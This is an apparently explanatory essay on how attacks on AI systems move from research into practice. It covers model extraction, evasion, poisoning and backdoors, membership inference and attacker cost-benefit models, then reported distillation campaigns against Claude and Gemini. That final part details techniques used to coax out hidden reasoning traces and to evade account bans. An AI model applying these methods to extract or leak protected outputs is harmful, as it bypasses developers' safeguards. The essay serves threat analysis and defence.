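# When attacks on AI systems move from research papers into practical use

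## The four kinds of attack and why most have stayed in papers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. An attacker may copy such a system by asking it questions, fool it with a doctored input, corrupt the data it learns from, or extract private records from it. The field is more than twenty years old and grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that very small changes to an image could make a neural network misread it. There are now thousands of papers on these attacks but comparatively few recorded cases of real attackers using them, and the attackers in those cases mostly relied on guesswork and old tricks.

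Extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. Suppose a company sells access to a model that reads invoices. A rival sends it many invoices, keeps the answers and trains its own model on the pairs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is legitimate with the owner's permission. The rival needs an account, suitable inputs and money for the queries, but no knowledge of the model's insides. The number of queries needed varies widely. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared 40 extraction papers in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). The attacks in 25 of the papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, and those in ten needed more.

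Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model gives the output the attacker wants. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a fraud detector that passes a fraudulent payment once the thief changes the amount from 100 euros to 101. The attacker must be able to submit at least one altered input and must have some way to find out which alteration will work, and finding this out takes most of the effort.

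In a poisoning attack, the attacker places data where a model will train on it or retrieve it, to change what the model does. Someone who controls a few of the devices that feed a network monitor could send it doctored examples until it learns to treat one kind of malicious traffic as harmless. If the planted behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present, it is called a backdoor, and the attacker must also get the trigger into the finished model's input. Above all, a poisoning attacker needs a way to write to the data. Researchers have often assumed a lot of this access. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared, the attacker tampered with 10 to 30 percent of the training set, and in the other three with more.

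Privacy attacks recover training data from a model or establish whether a given record was in that data. The second kind, called membership inference, can reveal sensitive information. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, anyone who has a neighbour's record and can show that the model was trained on it has learned the neighbour's diagnosis. The attacker needs the record and the model's output on it. Most published versions use one query per record, though some attackers first train imitation models to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and other records.

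### What the attacker can see

How hard these attacks are depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each part of an input to increase the model's error, and how much a small change will increase it. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, so they must either find useful changes by trial and error or build a surrogate, a stand-in model they control, compute gradients on that, and hope the attack transfers to the real target.

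Researchers use these words loosely, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) complained in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. In one paper, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the target and has no similar data, while in another the attacker starts with ready-made models for the same task. The "box" is nearly always the model alone, but an attacker in the world faces a whole system, with filters in front of the model and people behind it. A high success rate against a bare model is therefore weak evidence of how likely an attack is to work against a product.

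### Three grades of evidence

An attack is research-only if it works in papers or tests but no one has confirmed that a real adversary has used it. Evidence about attacks can be sorted into three grades: success in a laboratory, success against a deployed product, and use by an adversary. MITRE, an American non-profit, now uses nearly the same grades in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The catalogue gained a maturity level for each technique in October 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which hired testers play the attacker, or on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham (2026), who manages research programmes at MITRE, lists a filter for these levels among the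 catalogue's recent additions.

MITRE's middle level doesn't require success against a deployed product, since an attack on a realistic mock-up also qualifies. An attack at that level is still research-only. An attack can reach the top level only if somebody notices it. A company may never find out that a rival has copied its model, and a fraud that slips past a detector leaves no alarm to investigate. The absence of recorded attacks is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that attackers aren't attempting them.

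### What attackers were doing up to 2023

In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022 about 30 percent of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion attacks). In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues, some of them academics and others security staff at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, looked for such attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Of its more than 1,600 reports, two matched a search for "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning".

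So they turned to the logs of a security company. The company ran a commercial detector that looks at images of web pages to catch phishing, which uses fake login pages to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for a human to check. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then examined how each had confused the detector. They found 23 blurred logos, 20 cropped ones, 25 company names in altered lettering, and 16 pages that left out the company's name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and nothing suggested that the attackers had used gradients.

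This is good evidence that simple evasion works and that criminals use it, which puts evasion as a category in the top grade. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated evasion. The researchers acknowledge that no one can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker arrived at it. They also looked only at pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any well-made adversarial page that it passed with confidence.

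Their account of Facebook's spam defences explains why sophisticated attacks may not be worth the trouble. Research papers tend to assume a single classifier that reads a post and returns a verdict. At Facebook, a spammer has to pass checks for automated behaviour, then checks on whether the account is genuine, then checks on how the account acts, before reaching the model that reads the content. A spammer who fails does not learn which layer was responsible. The response may be a ban, a puzzle to solve or nothing at all for a while, and the same post can draw different responses at different times. Most black-box attacks depend on rapid repeated querying, which the outermost layer is designed to stop.

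The third case is a 2021 contest in which entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries, the runners-up 343, and the team in fourth place 9,982. By number of queries, the usual academic measure, the winners' attack was the most efficient. But it took two people, who made their last submission on day 42, while the single person in third place used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners spent some of those 42 days waiting to see what the others did, so the dates overstate their effort. They had first planned to copy the detectors and attack the copies, but they dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used, and relied on their knowledge of HTML instead.

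Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, explained the commercial logic in a 2022 Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He wrote that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces a variety of attacks with no obvious mark in common, not computing an adversarial example, and that plenty of more common attacks already got past detection.

Academic researchers at the time paid little attention to any of this. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks and defences that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only 20 percent included experiments on real systems, 63 percent involved images, and 27 percent never mentioned cost. These limits don't make the papers wrong, but they mean the research mostly addressed whether an attack is possible rather than whether a criminal would find it worth doing.

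### How much access outsiders have

Grosse and colleagues studied the same gap from the defenders' side. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 people who build or run AI systems at work what a third party could access. Every kind of attack they considered was possible against at least one respondent's system, so the academic threat models do match some real systems, but the proportions varied widely. About 35 percent of respondents had systems open to black-box evasion, about the same share had systems open to extraction, and 37.3 percent had systems open to membership inference. Only 4.1 percent, or about eleven people, had systems open to white-box evasion by outsiders, the setting for the most powerful attacks in the literature. Backdoors, which require access to both the training data and the finished model, were possible for 4.7 percent.

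Research also differed from practice in the number of queries it assumed. Eight of the eleven black-box evasion papers in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of respondents reported a limit in that range. 36.5 percent allowed no queries, around 16 percent allowed fewer than 100, and about another 16 percent set no limit. Grosse and colleagues conclude from this that academics assume too many queries, and for systems with tight limits they are right. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, and a substantial share of respondents, about 24 percent, allowed more than 1,000.

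The survey's figures probably understate exposure to poisoning. Only 6.6 percent of respondents said outsiders could access their training data directly. But many of those who kept their data closed had collected some of it from public sources, where a stranger could have tampered with it beforehand. Nearly half of all respondents also took models from third parties and trained them further. The results depend on what practitioners know about their own systems, and about a quarter left at least one of the main access questions blank. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater.

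Both studies are a baseline from before the recent spread of agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or making payments. The cases in Apruzzese and colleagues date from 2021 and 2022 and concern detectors and filters. Grosse and colleagues ran their survey in the first half of 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Neither study measured how often attackers in 2026 use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. Nor do the studies cover the campaigns to copy commercial language models by distillation that developers have reported since.

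### Two later checks

Research since then has still focused more on whether attacks succeed than on whether they are practical, at least for tabular data, the rows and columns on which banks and hospitals run many of their models. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers that propose new attacks on this kind of data. All 53 measured how often the attack succeeds, and 44 considered whether the altered record obeys the rules of the data, for example that ages can't be negative and debts must add up to the total. Only 19 tried the attack against a defence, 18 looked at the resources needed to run it, and 15 tested whether it transfers to another model. Eleven considered whether the altered record would look believable to someone who knows the field, and one measured success as the money a bank would lose.

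Some of these omissions matter less than others. Six papers checked that the altered record kept its original meaning, but Kireev and colleagues, whose own attack is in the review, argue that tabular data doesn't need this test, because an attacker who gets what they wanted with a valid record is a real threat whatever the record now means. The missing tests of cost, transfer and defences are harder to excuse, because these factors directly affect whether anyone would try the attack. The papers show some movement towards realistic assumptions about the attacker's access, since 32 of their 61 attacks are black-box and 23 are white-box.

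The obstacles to attacking network intrusion detection systems look hard to overcome. These systems monitor traffic on an organisation's network and alert its administrators to anything suspicious. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) ran gradient attacks on about 2,200 configurations of such a detector, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They call this assumption "intentionally generous" and say a real attacker would have neither the gradients nor any way to query the system.

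The full argument is in a companion paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023; revised March 2026). The detector's alarms go to the administrators, so an outsider who sends a suspicious packet does not find out whether it set one off. The attacker controls the packets, but the model's inputs are measurements that other software computes from them, and the attacker does not know which measurements the model uses. The measurements also depend on one another, so nobody can make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. Careless changes to a packet's header will get it discarded on arrival. An attacker who somehow gained enough control to read the detector's output could try variations until one got through, and would not need gradients.

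They also tested the attacks on models that keep changing. Attacks using gradients taken the same day sharply reduced the accuracy of all three detectors they built. After one daily retraining, the stolen gradients were out of date and accuracy was back above 90 percent. The experiment covered only three days of a single public dataset from 2018, so the result is suggestive but may not hold generally.

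elShehaby and Matrawy did find three published attacks that come close to being practical, each with a catch. Padding packets with random bytes requires no knowledge at all, but it can make the traffic easier to spot. Inferring the detector's behaviour from response times and processor load is slow, and the signals are unreliable. Training a surrogate on intercepted traffic avoids querying the target, but the paper that proposed it gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

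An intrusion detector is close to the worst target an attacker could pick, because outsiders can't see its outputs, its inputs are hard to alter, and simpler methods may get past it anyway. Many other AI systems are easier to attack, but attackers have still mostly not used the methods described in research papers. What would have to change for them to start using those methods?

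## When an attack pays: costs, gains and the easier route

A criminal choosing between attacks has to weigh what each one costs against what it brings in. The attacker's return, R, is

R = n(pV − c) − F − L

where n is the number of targets, p is the chance of success against each one, V is the gain from a success and c is the cost per target. F is the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once to develop the attack. L is the loss they can expect from getting caught, so a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 fine adds $5,000 to it.

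An attacker will adopt a method only if its return, R, is positive and higher than that of the best alternative route to the same goal.

### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented, and L is zero. A criminal is considering an attack from a research paper that would reach 100 targets, succeed against 20 percent of them and bring in $2,000 each time. Each target costs $50 to attack, and developing the attack costs $50,000. An average target is then worth 0.2 × $2,000 − $50, or $350. All 100 are worth $35,000, so the criminal loses $15,000 after paying for development. If somebody publishes working code and the development cost falls to $5,000, the same attack makes a profit of $30,000.

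The criminal still has no reason to use the research attack, because a crude attack earns more. The crude attack succeeds against only 5 percent of targets, but it reaches 1,000 of them at $1 each and costs $1,000 to set up, for a profit of $98,000. Cheaper development alone wouldn't close this gap, since the research attack would earn only $35,000 even if it cost nothing to develop. But it would earn more than the crude one if it reached at least 423 targets, even at the original development cost of $50,000.

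The ranking can also change if the crude attack becomes less effective. If defenders learn to block it and its success rate drops from 5 percent to 1 percent, it earns $18,000. That is less than the $30,000 from the cheaper version of the research attack, so the criminal switches. The two attacks earn the same when the crude one succeeds 1.6 percent of the time. If the research attack still cost $50,000 to develop, the criminal would stay with the crude one even at 1 percent.

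Hardening a system against simple attacks is therefore one of the conditions that bring sophisticated attacks into use. In the example, hardening still helps the defender by cutting the criminal's best available return from $98,000 to $30,000, but the defender should expect the next attack to differ from the last.

The comparison assumes that the criminal has to choose one attack. A gang with enough people could run both and collect both returns, as long as the attacks didn't hit the same victims. But most attackers are short of time, so working on one method leaves them less time for another.

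### Profit on average

The reasoning behind the formula comes from work on ordinary internet crime. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users come to so little harm when so many of them neglect their security. Their answer is that someone who attacks in bulk needs to make a profit across everyone they attack, including all the people on whom the attack fails. In slightly simplified notation, Florêncio and Herley write the expected gain as

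(1 − s) × (the sum of pᵢGᵢ over all users attacked) − C(N)

where s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is the gain from that user, and C(N) is the cost of reaching N users. To get from here to R, replace the sum with averages, split the cost into a fixed part and a part for each target, and subtract the expected loss from getting caught.

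If the richest targets are also the best defended, multiplying the average chance of success (p) by the average payoff (V) overstates the attacker's gains. p also has to cover every step needed to get the money, including the chance that nobody stops the payment afterwards. The success rates in most research papers on AI attacks cover only the step of fooling the model.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1 percent of customers do this and that each has $100 in the account. Suppose also that a script can find the dog's name for 1 percent of them, and the bank username for 1 percent of those. The attack then works on one customer in a million. If 100 criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each makes an average of a millionth of a dollar per customer attacked. Careful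 customers protect the careless ones, because criminals can't tell them apart in advance.

Attackers have difficulty telling good targets from everyone else. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers a case in which one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker then has to find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades and millions of cases to work with.

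Attacking everybody avoids the problem, but only when the cost per target is close to zero. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to its cost. He argues that few types of attack are scalable, because any step that needs human effort for each target rules an attack out. Scalable attacks also attract attention from defenders and rival criminals. Herley had argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that an attacker who works target by target needs victims worth far more than the average and must be able to identify them.

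Attacks on AI systems can differ in how much effort each target takes. An evasion attack that needs hundreds of queries to tune each input takes real effort for every target, while a single altered input that fools every customer's copy of the same product takes almost none per target.

A successful attacker still has to turn access into money. Thieves with stolen bank passwords need "mules", people who accept a reversible bank transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley argues that the supply of mules, rather than the supply of passwords, limits this business. He also cites an estimate that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. These cases predate the growth of ransomware, which gave criminals a more direct way to get paid, so they are a poor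 guide to what attackers earn today. They still show why V has to be the sum the attacker ends up with, which may be much less than the victim loses.

### The easier route

Florêncio and Herley assume that each attacker picks the attack with the highest expected gain, so a profitable attack can still go unused. Their example is a 2010 paper that described how to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen chip card without the right PIN. They saw little reason for criminals to bother, because European shops also accepted American cards that lacked this protection. The argument holds only while the unprotected cards are in use.

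Attackers' costs differ, which Florêncio and Herley use to explain why several attacks on the same kind of account exist side by side. Someone trained in machine learning may be able to build an attack in a week that a career fraudster would need a year to learn to build. A new method can therefore be profitable for a few specialists long before it is profitable for the average criminal, and the specialists can then sell it to other criminals.

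Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, consider when an attacker should replace an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The exploit works on a share θ of N machines at first, and as owners install patches at a rate λ, the number still vulnerable after time t falls to Nθe^(−λt). Because developing a new exploit costs much more than maintaining the old one, the attacker does best to wait until the old one no longer brings in enough.

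In the model, the attacker waits longer if the new exploit costs more. The wait is shorter if each machine brings in more revenue, or if the new exploit opens more machines that the old one can't. Even an ingenious exploit adds nothing if it reaches only machines the attacker could already reach. By the same logic, phishers whose blurred logos already get past a detector would gain little by learning to compute gradients.

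To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. They looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar machines. If attackers avoid new work, the second attack should most often exploit the same flaw as the first, less often a flaw in another version of the same software, and hardly ever a different flaw in the same version.

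Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind for every type of software. The rest of the predicted order held for plug-ins, was unclear for servers and was reversed for Internet Explorer. A single pair of exploits caused the reversal, and removing it restored the predicted order. Someone had made the second exploit with almost no effort, by rearranging the code of the first and renaming the variables. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent still used the same exploit.

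This is decent evidence of inertia, but it doesn't show how long attackers will put off using any particular AI attack. The researchers could not observe anyone's costs or revenue, and their regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Symantec's products also recorded only the attacks they recognised, so the data may underrepresent new ones. Allodi and colleagues consider another explanation, that very few people can write exploits, but think it fits badly with the busy underground market for exploits.

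That market also changes who pays the fixed cost, F. Most mass attackers buy or rent their tools from a shared pool, so one developer pays F in full and each customer pays a fraction of it. An attack can therefore spread if it is worth developing for just one person who can sell it.

Allodi and colleagues say they would have to revise their assumptions if defences that recognise every variant of an old attack became widespread. Attackers could then no longer keep the old exploit working with an easy disguise. As in the worked case, better defences against the familiar attack would push attackers towards an unfamiliar one.

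### Attackers who don't count in money

Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as well-resourced groups, often working for states, that pursue one target for months. Allodi and colleagues leave out these groups too, though they allow a mass attacker's revenue to include "kudos" on hacker forums. An earlier paper on the same idea, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), says industrial spies and intelligence services are hard to model because nobody can predict their motives and targets in advance, and there is little or no data to check a model against.

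Nobody can measure the value of a state secret or a hobbyist's reputation, and anyone free to choose V can make the formula fit whatever an attacker does. For attackers other than criminals, it is better to ask which terms differ. An intelligence officer working from home soil may run little risk of arrest, which makes L small, and may need only one success. A company that copies a competitor's model saves the cost of developing its own and has no stolen money to launder, but it has a name and assets, so a lawsuit could hurt it. A hobbyist enjoys the work and may not mind the hours. If the hobbyist then publishes the code, the fixed cost falls for everyone else.

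The formula can't predict what these attackers will do, but the idea of the easier route still applies because they also have limited staff and time.

### MD5, from papers to malware

The history of MD5 shows how an attack can move from research papers into practical use. MD5 is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. For years, companies signed software and website certificates by signing their MD5 fingerprints. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the malicious one.

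The dates here come from CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced the first MD5 collisions in 2004, but limits in the technique made it hard to exploit. In 2007 Marc Stevens, later at CWI, and two colleagues found a way to make two files collide even when they began with different content chosen by the attacker. In 2008 a larger team used this to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, one of the organisations that vouch for websites. Microsoft and several governments responded by barring certificate authorities from using MD5 signatures from January 2009. The researchers published their code that June, believing the danger had passed.

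Microsoft had overlooked one of its own licensing services, which kept signing with MD5. On 28 May 2012, security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, spying software that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Flame could pass as a Windows update because its makers had used a collision to get a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. They seem to have carried out the collision attack in February 2010, about six years after the first paper, and more than two years passed before anyone outside noticed.

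In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstruct the attack from the surviving certificate and estimate that one collision took about 40,000 hours on a single processor core, or three days on about 560 cores, which a university group could have managed. The whole attack took more work, because the attackers also had to time their request to the licensing service to within about a millisecond and probably failed many times. Alexander Sotirov, a member of the 2008 team, said in a press report that Information Security News reposted that the computing probably cost at most $200,000. According to Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says*, Stevens agreed that the attack had cost more than the one in 2008 but thought too little was known about the method to estimate the cost.

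Expertise probably cost Flame's makers more than computing did. CWI described the attack's design as world-class cryptanalysis, and the published code doesn't seem to have lowered the cost of that work. The makers used their own variant, which they may have begun developing before the code came out. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that it needed roughly 27 times as much computation as the best published attack. The makers apparently didn't care about elegance and wanted something that worked in reasonable time.

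The expense was worthwhile because of who the attackers were and what else they could have done. Experts are nearly certain that one or more states built Flame, and unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that it was a joint American and Israeli project. Its operators carefully chose their victims, who included government bodies and particular individuals. In the formula, n was small, V was very large, and disguising Flame as a Windows update made p high.

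Fillinger and Stevens point out that attacking Windows Vista and earlier versions did not require a collision, because an ordinary certificate from the licensing service was enough. Later versions rejected such certificates, so the collision gave the attackers access to machines they could not reach with the easier method. In Allodi and colleagues' model, this is the gain that matters most.

### Spectre, published but little used

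Spectre, by contrast, has seen little confirmed use by criminals or spies, even though the flaw affected most modern processors. Researchers disclosed this family of attacks in January 2018. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a program that measures them can infer data it is not allowed to read. Such leaks leave few marks, so some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

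Nobody has measured the terms for Spectre, but the way it works suggests why attackers left it alone. An attacker generally has to be running code on the victim's machine already, and by then often has simpler ways to steal a password. The leak can be slow, and the attacker may have to tune the attack to a particular processor and program, which raises c. Processor and software makers also began issuing fixes almost at once, which lowered p. Most potential users of Spectre still had an easier way in, unlike Flame's makers, who were after newer machines that their simple method couldn't reach.

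### Which term each development moves

The developments that could bring AI attacks into practical use act on different parts of the formula, and some act on more than one.

| Development | Terms it moves | How |
|---|---|---|
| More valuable models and targets | V rises | A copied model or a successful deception is worth more |
| Open weights | p rises; c and L fall | Attackers can prepare an attack on their own computers, out of the target's sight |
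| Agents with permissions | V rises | A fooled system can send money or data instead of only giving a wrong answer |
| Open data supplies | n rises; c falls | Outsiders can place material where many models will train on it or retrieve it |
| Sensitive training data | V rises | The records an attacker recovers are worth more |
| Cheap compute and automated tooling | F and c fall; n rises | Attacks take less skilled labour to develop and repeat |
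| Better defences against simple attacks | The return on the best alternative falls | The easier route stops paying |

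## Valuable models and the copying of their abilities

Extraction has moved further from research into practical use than most other attacks on AI models, mainly because V, the gain from a success, has grown. Copying an image classifier saves a rival some work, but copying a leading language model's programming skill can support a product with millions of users. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported that other firms were querying their models in bulk to copy the models' abilities.

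Developing a model's abilities independently takes a lot of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company that spends so much less can't run as many experiments, so it has good reason to learn from a competitor's finished model. It could try to recover the model's parameters, or just copy some of its abilities.

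### Recovering parameters

Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an ordinary customer could recover some of a commercial model's parameters exactly. They went after the final layer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

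s = Wx

The vocabulary may hold 50,000 tokens or more, while h was only 1,024 or 2,048 in the smaller models attacked. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W. An attacker who collects more than h lists can use singular value decomposition to count the independent patterns in them. That count equals h, and the attacker can also use the patterns to recover W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

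The companies' interfaces returned only the few highest scores, but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could work out the full list of scores by raising those of different tokens in turn. They recovered the final layers of Ada and Babbage, two small OpenAI models, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger OpenAI model, they found h and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to hinder the method.

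The attack was cheap and exact, but a competitor would have had little use for the result, because the final layer can't produce answers without all the layers before it. The campaigns that developers have disclosed since then tried to copy models' abilities instead.

### How a copying campaign works

A Chinese developer who wants answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, first has to get access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it also barred majority-Chinese-owned companies worldwide, a decision it expected to cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*.

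Lawfare describes a network of middlemen who provide access to Claude. Suppliers register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. If a forged document fails, agents may travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the identity check in person. Services known as transfer stations then relay customers' requests to Claude and hide where they came from. An AI company that wants to copy a model doesn't have to build this network itself, because many other kinds of users pay for these services and have already covered much of the fixed cost.

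The networks are also hard to shut down. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated traffic. In a later case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

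The next step is to send prompts aimed at a chosen skill. In an example from Anthropic, the prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic was receiving variations on it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

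Some companies took their questions from their own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, accuses two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using the developers' own models. The companies returned Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over one ten-day period.

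The most valuable material is often the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. A student model can learn more from worked solutions than from answers alone, so developers usually hide the traces or show only summaries. Copiers have tried several ways around this:

- DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.
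- Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude put its reasoning in the visible part of the reply.
- Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.
- One unnamed company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature meant to protect Claude's reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the raw trace, and the customer's software sends that reference back on the next turn so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into readable text.

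The raw transcripts still need work before anyone can train on them. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up. Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days in June 2026, and Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts to make them. The phone maker Xiaomi had Claude turn long conversations into tidier examples and judge the quality of answers.

The developer then uses the cleaned examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers. The developer can also use them to set up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Claude can also write the tasks or grade the attempts.

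A company can also obtain a model's outputs without querying the model. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. It also says that MiniMax set up a reselling business through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations itself.

### The reported scale

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's family of models. The prompts told Gemini to write its reasoning in the user's main language, apparently so that someone could copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it spotted the campaign in real time and protected the internal reasoning traces.

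The extraction attempts Google saw came from private companies and researchers around the world. During 2025, it saw no direct attacks on frontier models, the most capable models, by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google also points out that thieves once had to break into a company to steal this kind of technology, whereas anyone with an account can now try to copy a model.

Anthropic's figures are much larger. In February it reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and by September it was reporting far more.

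| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
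| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total, but copying may not have grown that much. The figures cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting and tracing campaigns. The counts also mix different activities. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up existing transcripts, and Moonshot's count includes requests it relayed for customers.

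OpenAI had been drawing attention to such copying since early 2025 but gave no comparable count. In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee, dated the same day as Google's report, OpenAI described networks of unauthorised resellers. It said Chinese companies had moved on from collecting reasoning traces to longer pipelines that also generate data, clean it and train on preferences between answers. Computer Weekly quotes the letter in *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

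### What a campaign might cost

None of these disclosures includes a price, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 2,000 in each exchange, and that the copier pays $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Those were Anthropic's list prices in early 2026 for Opus, its main line of large models. Each exchange then costs 9 cents, 4 for reading and 5 for writing.

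At that rate, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would cost about $1.4 million, shared among three companies. Alibaba's 151 million would cost $13.6 million. With 25,000 tokens per exchange in the same proportions, the totals would be $3.6 million and $34 million.

The split between tokens read and tokens written is a guess, and if the model wrote all of them, the bills would be nearly three times as high. But copiers probably pay less than the list price. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, transfer stations resell access at a fraction of that price, and some of the accounts Anthropic found used stolen cards or stolen access keys.

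The alternative is to pay people to write the examples. At an illustrative price of $50 per worked solution, a million solutions from programmers would cost $50 million, while a million exchanges with Claude would cost between $90,000 and $225,000 on the assumptions above. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, says Zyphra distils from models too. Its writer suspects that Chinese labs prefer distillation to hiring experts because it is vastly cheaper for much of the same quality.

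Copiers also seem to risk little by getting caught. Anthropic usually bans their accounts, but so far they have been able to replace them quickly. A company based in China may also have little to fear from an American lawsuit.

### How far to trust the accusers

The companies making these accusations have an interest in them, since they compete with the companies they accuse and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Outsiders also have to take much of the attribution on trust, because they are relying on Anthropic's own description of its evidence. The evidence it describes is of the right kind. Anthropic says it relied on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, and that it matched some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

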